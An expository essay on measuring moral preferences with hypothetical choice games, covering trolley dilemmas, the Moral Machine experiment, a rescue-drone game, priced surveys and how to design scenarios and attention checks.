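# Measuring Moral Preferences with Hypothetical Choice Games

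## What a moral choice game is and what it measures

A moral choice game is a task in which a person chooses between options in invented situations where moral values conflict. Researchers vary the situations, record the choices, and infer how much that person cares about each value. Some games show a series of pairs of options on a screen, while others are stories that the participant plays through. Psychologists use these games to study moral judgment, and some computer scientists hope to use them to teach machines what a particular user would want done.

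Suppose that in one round, two adults are in one burning building, one child is in another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one building. The participant sends the rescuer to the child.

If the participant meant it, that answer shows they don't think the rescuer should always save the larger number. It doesn't show their reason, which could be that the child has more years to live or is less able to get out alone. A different pair could help separate these reasons. If a frail man of eighty replaced the child, someone who cares about helplessness might still send the rescuer to him, while someone who counts years of life would not. The strength of the preference is also unknown, since the participant might switch at three adults or at thirty. The answer may not even reflect a preference, because a person who finds the options equal, or who thinks tossing a coin is fair, still has to send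 the rescuer somewhere. Some philosophers take the coin toss seriously. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought John Taurek might recommend one even with five lives on one side and one on the other.

Further rounds narrow these possibilities down, which is why a game has many of them.

### Preferences, and the choices that stand in for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. A moral preference is a person's ranking or weighting of outcomes or actions on moral grounds, rather than by taste or self-interest. Someone who saves the child because children have more life ahead of them is acting on a moral preference, unlike someone who picks the nearer building because it takes less effort.

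The definition covers actions as well as outcomes because outcomes alone can't explain some choices. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders were more likely to accept a split of 8 to 2 when the proposer's only alternative had been 10 to 0 than when it had been 5 to 5. The money on offer was the same both times, so no ranking of payoffs can explain the difference. Capraro and Perc argue that people want to follow their own standards of right and wrong, beyond the economic consequences, and they call this a moral preference. Other researchers use the phrase more loosely. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions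 made in 42 countries*, apply it to answers about invented accidents. Two papers on "moral preferences" may therefore rest on very different evidence, since one may record choices about real money and the other clicks in response to hypothetical questions.

Many games use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the listed options and cannot answer "neither" or "both equal". This format builds in what logicians call completeness, the assumption that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, where ≽ means "at least as good as". People's preferences are not always complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say which she prefers, the death of two particular acquaintances or the death of one particular friend. More thought would settle some such cases in exactly one way and could settle others in several ways, but nothing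 would settle the rest, because the person has no common basis for comparing the two losses. Under forced choice, people in all of these cases must still pick an option, so their answers look the same as those of people with a clear preference.

A related assumption is transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A researcher needs at least three pairs to check it, and people can violate it for understandable reasons. The same encyclopedia entry describes a chooser whose preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments form a cycle, because the chooser bases each comparison on a different ball. In a moral game, number of lives, age and blame could produce the same kind of cycle.

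A hypothetical choice is one that the person knows will have no effect outside the task. A consequential choice has a real effect on someone, such as paying or hurting them, or the person choosing believes it will. Researchers infer stated preferences from what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences from what they do when the choice is consequential. The concept of revealed preference comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states, though most economists have not gone that far. Even under his definition, a hypothetical game would be awkward evidence, because the participant has actually chosen only which button to press, not the outcome it stands for.

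A hypothetical choice game measures stated preferences. This is easy to forget because participants make decisions, sometimes under time pressure, instead of giving opinions as they would in a survey. The field's vocabulary can also obscure it. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked people to type a number from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to act in an imagined emergency, and labelled the column of answers in their chart "Behavior". Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, are stricter and count choice experiments as stated-preference methods, even though participants only make choices. Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between hypothetical and consequential choices in the same situation, and its size and direction vary between fields.

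### From the questionnaire to the field

Tasks for measuring moral preferences fall roughly on a scale, here from the least lifelike to the most.

1. A rating questionnaire. People who fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one of twenty tests in the review by Ryan, Formosa and colleagues, *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research*, mark how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being."
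2. Paired scenarios. On the Moral Machine, a website built around dilemmas for self-driving cars, Awad and colleagues showed visitors two pictures of a railway accident side by side and had them pick what a bystander should do.
3. A played story. In a game by Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, the player flies a firefighting drone over a city and must decide, for instance, whether to enter a restricted area such as an airport to rescue people there.
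4. An economic game with money. In one version of the dictator game, a participant receives $10 and decides how much of it, if any, to give to someone else.
5. A field decision. A taxpayer decides whether to evade tax; *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) cites a field experiment in which moral reminders reduced evasion among Norwegian taxpayers.

The scale combines how real a situation looks with whether anything depends on the answer, although the two can vary independently. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* reports a version of the trolley dilemma set in virtual traffic, which is far more vivid than a pair of pictures but just as hypothetical. The dictator game has no realistic setting, but its choices affect how much money people take home. In this list, the line between hypothetical and consequential choices falls between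 the played story and the economic game.

Haghani and colleagues drew up a similar scale for economics. The bottom level is online surveys. The next is tasks such as a driving simulator in which participants sit through the travel times and pay real tolls, and the top is records of how people behave when no observer influences them. The researchers rank these records highest because people who know they are being monitored may behave differently, and people who report their own past choices may misremember them or want to look good.

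Researchers have less control when they move from hypothetical scenarios to real behavior. In a pair of scenarios, they can change the child's age and nothing else. But a Norwegian who pays their taxes in full may be honest or may just fear an audit. The Norwegian experiment is still informative because the reminder presumably affected people's sense of right and wrong without changing their tax rates. The way a choice is described can also affect what people do when real money is at stake. Capraro and Perc describe an experiment with two versions of the dictator game. In one, the dictator started with the whole $10 and could give some away. In the other, the two players started with equal shares, and the dictator could give, take or do nothing. Dictators were more generous in the second version, and people rated taking from the recipient as far less appropriate than not giving.

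Consequential tasks also mostly involve modest sums of money, which I suspect is their biggest limitation for anyone studying life-and-death choices. No researcher could stage the two burning buildings for real, so hypothetical answers are usually the only evidence available on the gravest trade-offs.

### The trolley problem

Most experiments on grave trade-offs descend from one family of thought experiments. Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto a side track and kill one. Nearly everyone thinks the driver may steer, but also that a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients, even though both choices trade one life for five. Foot's explanation was that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, whereas the driver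 will kill someone either way and so should kill as few as possible.

Thomson challenged this explanation with cases in which a bystander, rather than the driver, makes the decision. In the switch version, the driver has fainted and the bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's principle implies that he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

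Thomson argued that the bystander at the switch makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and that turning a trolley does not in itself violate anybody's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. Another common explanation is the principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm that is a side effect of pursuing a good end from harm that is a means to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). The man on the side track dies as a side effect, while the man on the bridge is used to stop the trolley. Thomson gave a counterexample to relying too heavily on this principle, in which the side track loops back towards the five and only the one man's body stops the trolley. He is now a means to saving them, but she still thought the bystander may turn the trolley.

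Psychologists adopted these cases as measuring instruments and called them sacrificial dilemmas, meaning situations in which harming fewer people prevents harm to more. Awad and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice at the switch, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. This order looks reliable because it was the same in every country. The percentages call for more caution, because participants had chosen to visit a popular website and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. The 51% on the footbridge also differs greatly from Thomson's unanimous "no", but her poll was informal, and Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance has risen among younger generations.

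The wording of the question also matters. Thomson asked what is permissible, Awad and colleagues asked what the bystander should do, and other researchers asked what the participant would do. In one earlier study that Jiang and Harvey cite, 85% of people said they would act, but only 65% thought it permissible. The gap was reversed in Jiang and Harvey's own study, where participants' estimates of how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable were higher than their own likelihood of acting.

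### "Utilitarian" and "deontological" answers

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Experimenters use these terms to classify people's answers. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* codes "yes, morally acceptable" as a utilitarian judgment and "no" as a deontological one in both the switch and footbridge dilemmas.

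The rule is convenient, but it makes it easy to mistake someone who gives a "utilitarian" answer for a utilitarian. Kahane (2015) points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that philosophers devised the trolley cases to settle a problem within deontological ethics, and that ordinary morality already takes the number of deaths into account. A person can think that five deaths are worse than one and still believe in promises, property and special duties to family. A utilitarian rejects all of these as independent constraints, and one answer about a trolley doesn't show that a person does so. Some early test materials also mislabelled answers. One dilemma asked about murdering an annoying architect, and researchers coded approval as "utilitarian", though no utilitarian would recommend the murder.

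Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found evidence for the complaint in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. People who gave more "utilitarian" answers showed no more impartial concern for others. They also tended to have more egocentric attitudes and to identify less with humanity as a whole.

A "no" is just as hard to interpret. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people trusted others less for endorsing the sacrifice, and they found less endorsement in countries where people have few chances to replace friends they lose. Some people who refuse to push the man may be respecting his rights and others protecting their reputations, so the two labels can safely be applied to answers but not to the people who give them.

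### Three things to find out about any game

Deshmukh and colleagues built their drone game on the premise that it measures something a questionnaire misses, because people are not fully aware of their own ethical preferences and so cannot report them accurately. That is plausible, but they left the comparison with questionnaires, and any trial with real users, to future work.

A person's answers may not be stable. If someone sends the rescuer to the child on Monday and to the adults on Friday, a weight calculated from Monday's answers is of little use. Deshmukh and colleagues expect ethical preferences to differ between contexts and to change over time, so a shift may reflect a different scenario or a real change of mind rather than a careless click.

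Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a person's answers in a task predict what that person does in another situation. It is hard to test because the measurement can change the behavior it is supposed to predict. Capraro and Perc report that when experimenters had people state what they thought was morally right just before a dictator game, donations rose strongly, and the effect carried over into a second game. If a researcher runs a moral choice game and then watches how the participants handle money an hour later, the participants' behavior may partly reflect having been asked about morality.

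## Choosing between a questionnaire and a choice game

The easiest way to find out what people value is to ask them. A moral choice game takes longer to design and play, so it is worth using only if people's choices reveal something that their ratings don't. Games fix only some of the faults of rating questions, and a well-made survey can fix several of those too.

### What goes wrong with ratings

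The Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes the item "It can never be right to kill a human being." A respondent can agree strongly without giving anything up, because nobody dies as a result. In the trolley switch dilemma, acting on the same belief means letting five people die. Most people in the 42-country survey chose to sacrifice one man to save the five, and some of them would probably have agreed with the item beforehand. Their ratings would have shown that they cared about not killing, but not how much they would give up for it.

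Ratings also let people endorse values that conflict. In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024), participants rated plain descriptions of four moral theories from 1 to 5. One participant gave utilitarianism a 5 and gave a 4 to both deontology and divine command theory, which holds that right and wrong depend on God's commands. Those ratings may be sincere, but they don't help predict what this person would do if the greatest good required breaking a commandment.

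People answering a questionnaire can also make themselves look good without giving anything up. An egoism scale that Seakgwa used includes the statement "it is better to be humble and honest than important and dishonest", and few people will admit to disagreeing. Ryan and colleagues warn that on sensitive subjects such as morality, people tend to give the answers they think others will find acceptable.

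Even an honest respondent to a questionnaire may not know the reasons for their moral judgments. Over and Greenberg, in *Research Report*, describe a person whose dog is killed by a car and who then cooks and eats it. Of the 118 people who rated this act, 26% gave it the highest possible score for immorality and 8% gave it the lowest. Many people who condemn the act struggle to say why. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone stays certain that an act is wrong but can't find a reason. Ryan and colleagues note that people have no direct access to their own intuitive processes, so a person who explains a gut reaction may be making up the reasons afterwards.

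A moral choice game makes people choose between values, so they can't rate every value as most important. It also lets them react to a case without having to state a principle. But a hypothetical game does nothing to stop participants from giving answers that make them look good. Sending the rescuer to the child requires no more sacrifice than agreeing on a questionnaire that children matter, and anyone who wants to look kind can usually work out which option to choose.

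Nor does it take a game to get away from abstract wording. Over and Greenberg had 359 Americans rate about 130 short scenarios each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored how far each scenario involved such things as dishonesty or disloyalty, and a human settled the larger disagreements. For each participant, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from these scores, then tested it on scenarios they had held back. For the median participant the formula accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings. More than half of the participants needed eight or fewer of the fifteen moral dimensions in the final version, and none needed all fifteen. (A zero doesn't prove indifference, because the dimensions overlap.)

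So people can give usable information about their values with a slider, even if they can't describe those values. But the formula only predicts more ratings. It could be accurate and still poorly predict what the same people would do when two of those dimensions conflicted.

### What a good questionnaire has going for it

Ryan and colleagues recommend standard questionnaires to videogame researchers, mainly because anyone can repeat them in identical form and because psychologists have already tested many of them for reliability and validity. An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent results, both when the same person takes it twice and across items meant to measure the same thing. It is valid if it measures what its designers say it measures. A new game starts with no evidence of either. Some questionnaires also have a long history, and researchers have followed scores on the Defining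 Issues Test, a survey of moral judgment, for long enough to see how people develop over the years.

Questionnaires are also short. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures how far someone leans towards utilitarian views, has nine items, while Over and Greenberg's public tool needs ratings of at least 45 scenarios.

### The rescue-drone game

The drone game that Deshmukh and colleagues built at the University of Southampton has three types of dilemma, one for each of three traditions in ethics:

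- **Utilitarian.** Two buildings catch fire at once, one with many people inside and one with few, and the player decides between them.
- **Virtue.** People need rescuing from a place that is dangerous for the drone, such as a building that stores fireworks. Going in counts as bravery.
- **Deontological.** The fire is in a restricted area such as an airport or a dock, and the player decides whether to enter anyway.

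At the end, the program estimates how closely the player's choices fit each tradition and displays the result.

The 2025 paper had no data from players, so the game's advantage over questionnaires was still a hypothesis. The dilemmas also may not separate the three traditions. Most deontologists would send the drone to the fuller building too, so that choice does little to identify utilitarians. The fireworks building puts the drone at risk rather than the player, and a utilitarian would willingly lose a machine to save people. A player who stays out of the airport may respect rules, or may worry about bringing down a plane. Putting the larger group inside the restricted area and the smaller group outside it would at least make a utilitarian and a rule-follower choose differently.

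The game may still be at least as good as a questionnaire. It may well hold people's attention better, and a player who has to act within a situation may notice considerations that a rating scale would not bring to mind. To find out which is the better measure, a researcher would have to give both to the same people and check which one more accurately predicts something else they do.

### What direct comparisons have found

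Seakgwa's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town shows how hard it is to do such a comparison well. It grew out of a design for machines that would follow whichever moral theory their user picked. Most users can't name their theory, so Seakgwa built three programs to identify it, none of which was a game. In the first, people rated 34 statements from existing scales, including the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. In the second, they rated 31 short scenarios. In the third, they read thought experiments and picked which of four principles they would apply to each. The software then classed each person as a utilitarian, a deontologist, an egoist or a believer in divine command theory.

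Seakgwa randomly assigned each participant to one of the three programs. Afterwards, everyone rated plain descriptions of the four theories and judged seven new scenarios, to check whether the programs had identified their moral views correctly. The programs did not differ significantly in accuracy. However, only 20 of the 40 people who started completed everything, of whom three had used the statements, nine the scenarios and eight the thought experiments. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1. Seakgwa calculated that reliably detecting even a correlation of 0.9 takes about seven people, so the result provides almost no evidence about which method is best.

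Across all 20 people's answers to the final checks, agreement with the description of utilitarianism had no relationship with utilitarian answers to the new scenarios (a correlation of −0.04). The same was true of deontology (0.04), but the correlation for divine command theory was 0.67. Twenty people are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.6, so a strong link for utilitarianism would probably have shown up. Seakgwa suspects that most people have no single moral theory for a program to find. That may be right, but only two of the new scenarios tested each theory, and two badly chosen ones would produce the same results.

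A much larger comparison favors surveys. *The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) studied risk taking, patience, trust, altruism, and people's willingness to reward kindness and to punish unfairness. In the study, 409 students at the University of Bonn made choices for real money and answered 199 survey items. They did the paid experiment and the survey questions for each preference a week apart, so that they would feel less pressure to make their answers match. The researchers then tried every combination of items and chose two per preference that predicted the paid choices well.

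The table gives the size of the correlation between each type of answer and the paid choices.

| Preference | Hypothetical choice | Self-rating | Both chosen items together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Patience | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Trust | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Altruism | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Rewarding kindness | 0.56 | none chosen | 0.58 |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

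Unpaid survey answers predicted paid behavior for all six preferences, which supports using surveys. But the best single survey item was usually a hypothetical version of the paid experiment. For trust, the amount students said they would send to a stranger in an imaginary investment game predicted their paid behavior far better than their general opinion of other people's intentions did. This supports asking for choices instead of self-descriptions, and a questionnaire can ask for such a choice in one line.

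Altruism is the preference closest to morality, and the hypothetical choice had almost no advantage over the self-rating in predicting it. The paid measure was how much students gave to charity. The amount they said they would donate from a €1,000 lottery win predicted their actual giving only marginally better than their rating of their own willingness to give. When the researchers combined the two answers, the self-rating carried more weight.

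A correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in donations, but no survey could be expected to reach a correlation close to 1, because people's paid choices vary over time. When 44 people went through the same paid experiments twice, a week apart, their first choices predicted their second ones imperfectly. The larger limitation is that these were students dividing modest sums, and an item that predicts a donation may be useless for predicting whom someone would rescue.

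Another reason Falk and colleagues kept self-ratings in the module was that earlier research had found that people's general rating of their own willingness to take risks predicted behaviors as different as holding risky assets, being self-employed and smoking. Questions about sums of money may predict financial decisions better but other behavior worse. With moral choice games too, a more detailed setting probably makes it less clear that the answers apply to other settings.

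### Putting a price on survey answers

Seror (2023), in *The Priced Survey Methodology*, proposes a middle way in which people answer the same survey several times on a limited budget. In the trial, participants rated their agreement with two statements from 0 to 10. One was roughly that people should look after themselves first, and the other that helping others is a fundamental value. In the first round they answered freely. In each of the next eight rounds, the answers started at the ends of the scales, and participants had to spend credits to move them. The prices varied, and participants always had two credits fewer than they needed to return to their free answers.

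Suppose someone's free answer is 5 on both statements. In the next round both answers start at 0, and each point costs one credit for self-interest and two for helping. Returning to 5 and 5 would cost 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15 credits, but she has 13. She can afford 5 for self-interest and 4 for helping, or 3 and 5. In the first case she compromises on helping and in the second on self-interest. After eight rounds, her compromises should show which answer she cares more about. Seror describes her preferences with the function

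u(q) = −½ Σ aₛ(qₛ − bₛ)²

where qₛ is her answer to statement s, bₛ is her ideal answer, and aₛ is how much it matters to her to stay near that ideal. Two people may both have an ideal of 8 for helping others, while one gives it up at the first opportunity and the other spends every credit defending it. An ordinary rating can capture b at best. The priced survey is meant to recover a as well.

The method includes a consistency test from consumer economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a participant picks answer A in a round when she had enough credits for B, this shows that she likes A at least as much as B. She contradicts herself if she picks B in another round when she could have picked A and had credits left over. A contradiction can also involve a longer loop of choices across several rounds. Seror proves that a person's answers pass the test exactly when they fit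 some set of preferences with one best answer and satisfaction that falls smoothly with distance from it.

Seror tried this on 100 online participants, who took under five minutes on average. Their mean score was 0.92 on an index where 1 means no contradictions, and about 60% had none. However, nearly half of people clicking at random would also have had none, since random answers broke the rule only 54% of the time in Seror's simulations.

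Passing the consistency test also doesn't show that someone answered honestly, because a person who flatters themselves in the same way in every round is perfectly consistent. The prices made people choose between two answers, but the credits weren't money and everyone received the same dollar for taking part, so neither answer changed what they were paid.

In the trial's strangest result, the ideal answers Seror estimated from all the rounds had no correlation with the answers people gave freely. Seror suggests that ordinary survey answers may be poor guides to people's ideals, but admits that the sample was small and the conditions uncontrolled. The estimates could just as well be mostly noise. The design is also awkwardly circular, because Seror sets the budgets by assuming that the free answer is the ideal and putting it just out of reach. If the free answer isn't the ideal, it is hard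 to know what the other eight rounds measured. The idea seems better than its first trial and is worth testing again with more participants and a harder consistency test.

### Playing as oneself or as a character

Players in a story game may make choices that don't reflect their moral preferences, a problem that rating scales mostly avoid. A player who lets a building burn may not care about the people inside, or may be curious about what happens next or enjoy playing a ruthless character. Players also try to win, so someone in the drone game might avoid the fireworks building just to keep the drone undamaged.

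Ryan and colleagues distinguish how players' morality affects their play from how play affects their morality. Anyone who wants to infer values from a game needs to understand the first. Ryan and colleagues surveyed the field and found plenty of theory about moral videogames but little experimental testing, so a designer shouldn't assume that players choose according to their own values. They see an opportunity in players being able to act on moral choices without hurting anyone, but this safety also makes it easy to try out somebody else's morals.

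A more lifelike setting isn't necessarily a better way to measure people's values. Seakgwa cites an experiment in which 60 people judged moral dilemmas in virtual reality differently from people who were given the same dilemmas in other formats. This shows that presentation affects choices, but immersion could either bring out people's real values or distract from them.

One way to check for role-play is to have players fill in a moral questionnaire beforehand and see whether it predicts what they do in the game. This fits the study designs that Ryan and colleagues outline. If people who score high on caring for others also spare more characters, they are probably playing at least partly as themselves. Finding no link would be harder to interpret, since the questionnaire might be at fault. A more direct test would use three groups: one told to choose as they would in real life, one told to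 play the character, and one given no instruction. If the group given no instruction chooses like the group told to play the character, the game is measuring players' ideas about the character.

### When a questionnaire is enough

A questionnaire is the right tool when the researcher wants to know which principles people endorse rather than how they would apply them. For example, someone studying whether support for an absolute ban on killing has fallen between generations needs agreement ratings. Answers to a trolley problem would be harder to interpret because they also depend on how people apply the principle.

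A questionnaire is often enough for comparing groups. Random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in an average, so a modest correlation with behavior can still be useful. But if people in one group flatter themselves more than people in the other, averaging won't remove that bias from the comparison. A questionnaire that explains 18% of the variation in behavior is far too weak to use alone when acting on behalf of one person, and a game would have to predict behavior much better to justify replacing it.

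It makes sense to look first for existing questions that other researchers have checked against the behavior being studied. For charitable giving, two questions from Falk and colleagues may be enough. Ratings alone won't show how much of one value a person would trade for another, but a few hypothetical choices in an ordinary survey might. A played story should come after that, once a pilot has shown that the story predicts something the survey choices don't.

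Switching from a questionnaire to a hypothetical game won't help much if the main worry is that participants will make themselves look good. To address that worry, the researcher needs choices in which participants actually give something up.

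## Writing the scenarios and the options

A choice game can reveal a value only if that value can affect which option players choose. If every child in a game is crossing the road legally, no analysis can separate a preference for children from a preference for people who obey traffic signals, however many people play. The researcher has to prevent this confounding when writing the scenarios.

The Moral Machine is a good example because its designers published so much about how they built it. The 42-country trolley survey came from a separate mode of the site. In the main mode, visitors judged accidents involving a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each round showed two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving,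 under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" A different group of characters died in each picture, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

### Turning values into features

The first step is to choose the values that will conflict. The second is to turn each value into a feature, something in the scenario that can differ between the two options. For instance, concern for the young becomes the age of the people in the road. The Moral Machine had nine features, listed here from the strongest preference to the weakest.

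| Feature | Groups or actions compared | Visitors favored |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans or pets | Humans |
| Number | More characters or fewer | More |
| Age | Younger or older | Younger |
| Law | Crossing legally or illegally | Legally |
| Social status | Executives or homeless people | Executives |
| Fitness | Fitter or less fit | Fitter |
| Gender | Women or men | Women |
| Role | Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians |
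| Intervention | Staying on course or swerving | Staying on course |

Each feature needs levels, which are the particular forms it can take. Age had three levels: children, adults and elderly people. The program matched a boy with a man or an elderly man, and a girl with a woman or an elderly woman, so that gender never differed along with age. For number, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus one to four extra. The extra characters could be any of the site's twenty, including a cat, so the larger group didn't always contain more humans.

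Social status was harder to measure. The scenario generator treated pregnant women, doctors and executives as having high "social value", and homeless people and criminals as having low value. A visitor who saves a pregnant woman instead of a criminal may be responding to the pregnancy or the crime rather than to status. Awad and colleagues based their published estimate only on rounds that compared executives with homeless people. Even in those rounds, visitors were looking at small drawings, which Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* described as people with briefcases and hunched figures in tattered coats. Some visitors may have taken a hunched figure for someone old or ill. A simple precaution is to have a few people describe each picture in their own words before the study begins.

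### Varying the features independently

Visitors played in sessions of 13 rounds. Each of the six features that describe the characters (species, number, age, status, fitness and gender) was the focus of two rounds, and the remaining round was completely random. In the 12 focused rounds, the program randomized the other three features: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

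This randomization lets a researcher attribute a difference in choices to a single feature. Young characters were about as likely as old ones to be jaywalking or riding in the car, so these factors balance out when the researcher compares how often visitors spared each age group. Random sampling also removes the need to show all of the roughly 26 million combinations, which would have been impossible.

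Some combinations make no sense. A passenger can't jaywalk, so the program never attached a traffic signal to passengers. This restriction could have distorted the comparison between passengers and pedestrians. If visitors were less willing to save jaywalkers, pedestrians would have seemed less worth saving on average, because only pedestrians could break the law. Awad and colleagues avoided this by comparing the two groups only in scenes without signals.

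The rules for pairing groups also affect the size of the estimated effects. In the gender rounds, men always faced women. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to rounds with similar groups on both sides would halve the estimated effects of gender, age, species, fitness and status and increase those of law, role and intervention, without any change in people's preferences. Comparing estimates from two games is therefore risky without checking how each one paired its options.

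### Balancing position and wording

People may lean towards the option on the left or the one they read first. Suppose one in ten players always clicks on the left, and the rest are evenly split between saving a child and saving an adult. If the child is always on the left, 55% of choices will spare the child, and the researcher will mistake the extra five percentage points for a moral preference. The Moral Machine swapped the two pictures at random and varied the order of the rounds. It also played a short animation between rounds to give visitors time to clear their minds.

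The descriptions of the two options should be about equally long and equally vivid, and if one contains the word "kill", so should the other. Translation can upset this balance. For each of the nine languages other than English, two bilingual native speakers translated the Moral Machine's text and then translated it back to catch changes in meaning.

### Checking that people understand and pay attention

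A comprehension check asks about the facts of a scenario, such as how many people die if the car swerves. The Moral Machine didn't require visitors to answer such questions, but they could click a button to read a description of each outcome. Awad and colleagues found that people who read the descriptions had stronger preferences, in the same directions as everyone else's. Those people may just have been more careful, but the difference could also arise if some of the others misread the pictures.

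An attention check can also be too demanding. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave participants in their main study three attention checks, one of which required setting three sliders according to arithmetic rules. They excluded 647 of 2,999 people, more than a fifth, for failing at least one. In another of their studies, participants only had to say what day yesterday was and what they had eaten for breakfast, and 16 of 1,009 failed. Questions about the scenario itself are a better test, because someone can have trouble with sliders and still have moral preferences worth measuring. Bigman and Gray did set the exclusion rules for their main study in advance, so they could not choose whom to drop after seeing the answers.

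An easy pair serves a similar purpose. It is a round in which nearly everyone should give the same answer, so a wrong answer suggests carelessness. Someone clicking at random has a 50% chance of passing one such round but only a 12.5% chance of passing three.

The answer has to be obvious on any reasonable moral view. A choice between saving five people and saving one is unsuitable, because someone who would toss a coin, as Taurek might, would fail half the time for a principled reason. A choice between saving humans and saving pets is also unsuitable, because the strength of that preference differed between parts of the world. It is safer to ask whether the car should swerve and kill a pedestrian or stay on course and harm nobody.

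### What the Moral Machine found

Awad and colleagues reported each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in an option's chance of being picked when one feature changes and the others vary at random. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Every age round set a younger group against an older one, so visitors must have spared the younger group about three times in four. The weakest effect was 0.06 for staying on course, which is a split of about 53 to 47 in its favor.

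The researchers also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than the adult's, and visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs. Some visitors may sincerely value a criminal's life less than a dog's, but people also give such answers when they are playing around.

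To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 participants and grouped those with similar sets of preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

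The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. All three clusters favored pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, to about the same degree. Language doesn't seem to explain the clusters, because they reappeared when the researchers analyzed only the answers from people who had relied on the pictures.

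Other patterns also made sense. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries favored executives over homeless people more strongly. Random clicking wouldn't produce such patterns, so the answers carry information about the people who gave them. It is less clear whether those people would want a car to act on their answers.

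### Why the designers built a game, and what it cost them

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) say they wanted a tool that could reach very large numbers of people and assign them to scenarios at random. They also wanted to start a public discussion about the ethics of self-driving cars. An ordinary survey can handle two or three features, but testing nine in combination requires far more answers, and comparing countries multiplies the number again. Awad and colleagues thought running such a design on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible.

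The designers therefore made the site entertaining. They included characters such as doctors and criminals mostly to make the rounds less repetitive. At the end of a session, visitors saw which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most and how they compared with other players, and they could share the results with friends. The site went viral. *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, a page on one designer's website, Rahwan.me, gives the eventual total as over 100 million decisions.

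The main drawback was the loss of control over who took part. Only 27% of the people who gave their details were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population by gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an interest in life-and-death dilemmas.

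The results page was also a drawback, because someone who learns that they keep sacrificing old men may play differently next time. The researchers repeated the analysis using only each visitor's first completed session, before the visitor had seen any results, and the effects had the same direction and order.

The scenarios were also much simpler than real accidents. The car could only stay on course or swerve, and every character's fate was certain. The designers left out the option of stopping safely because they wanted visitors to face a difficult decision. They argued that realistic crashes would involve so many factors that the answers would apply only to those crashes. That is a fair defense of using simple scenarios to find general principles. It doesn't justify programming a car from the answers, and the designers say the answers alone aren't enough for that.

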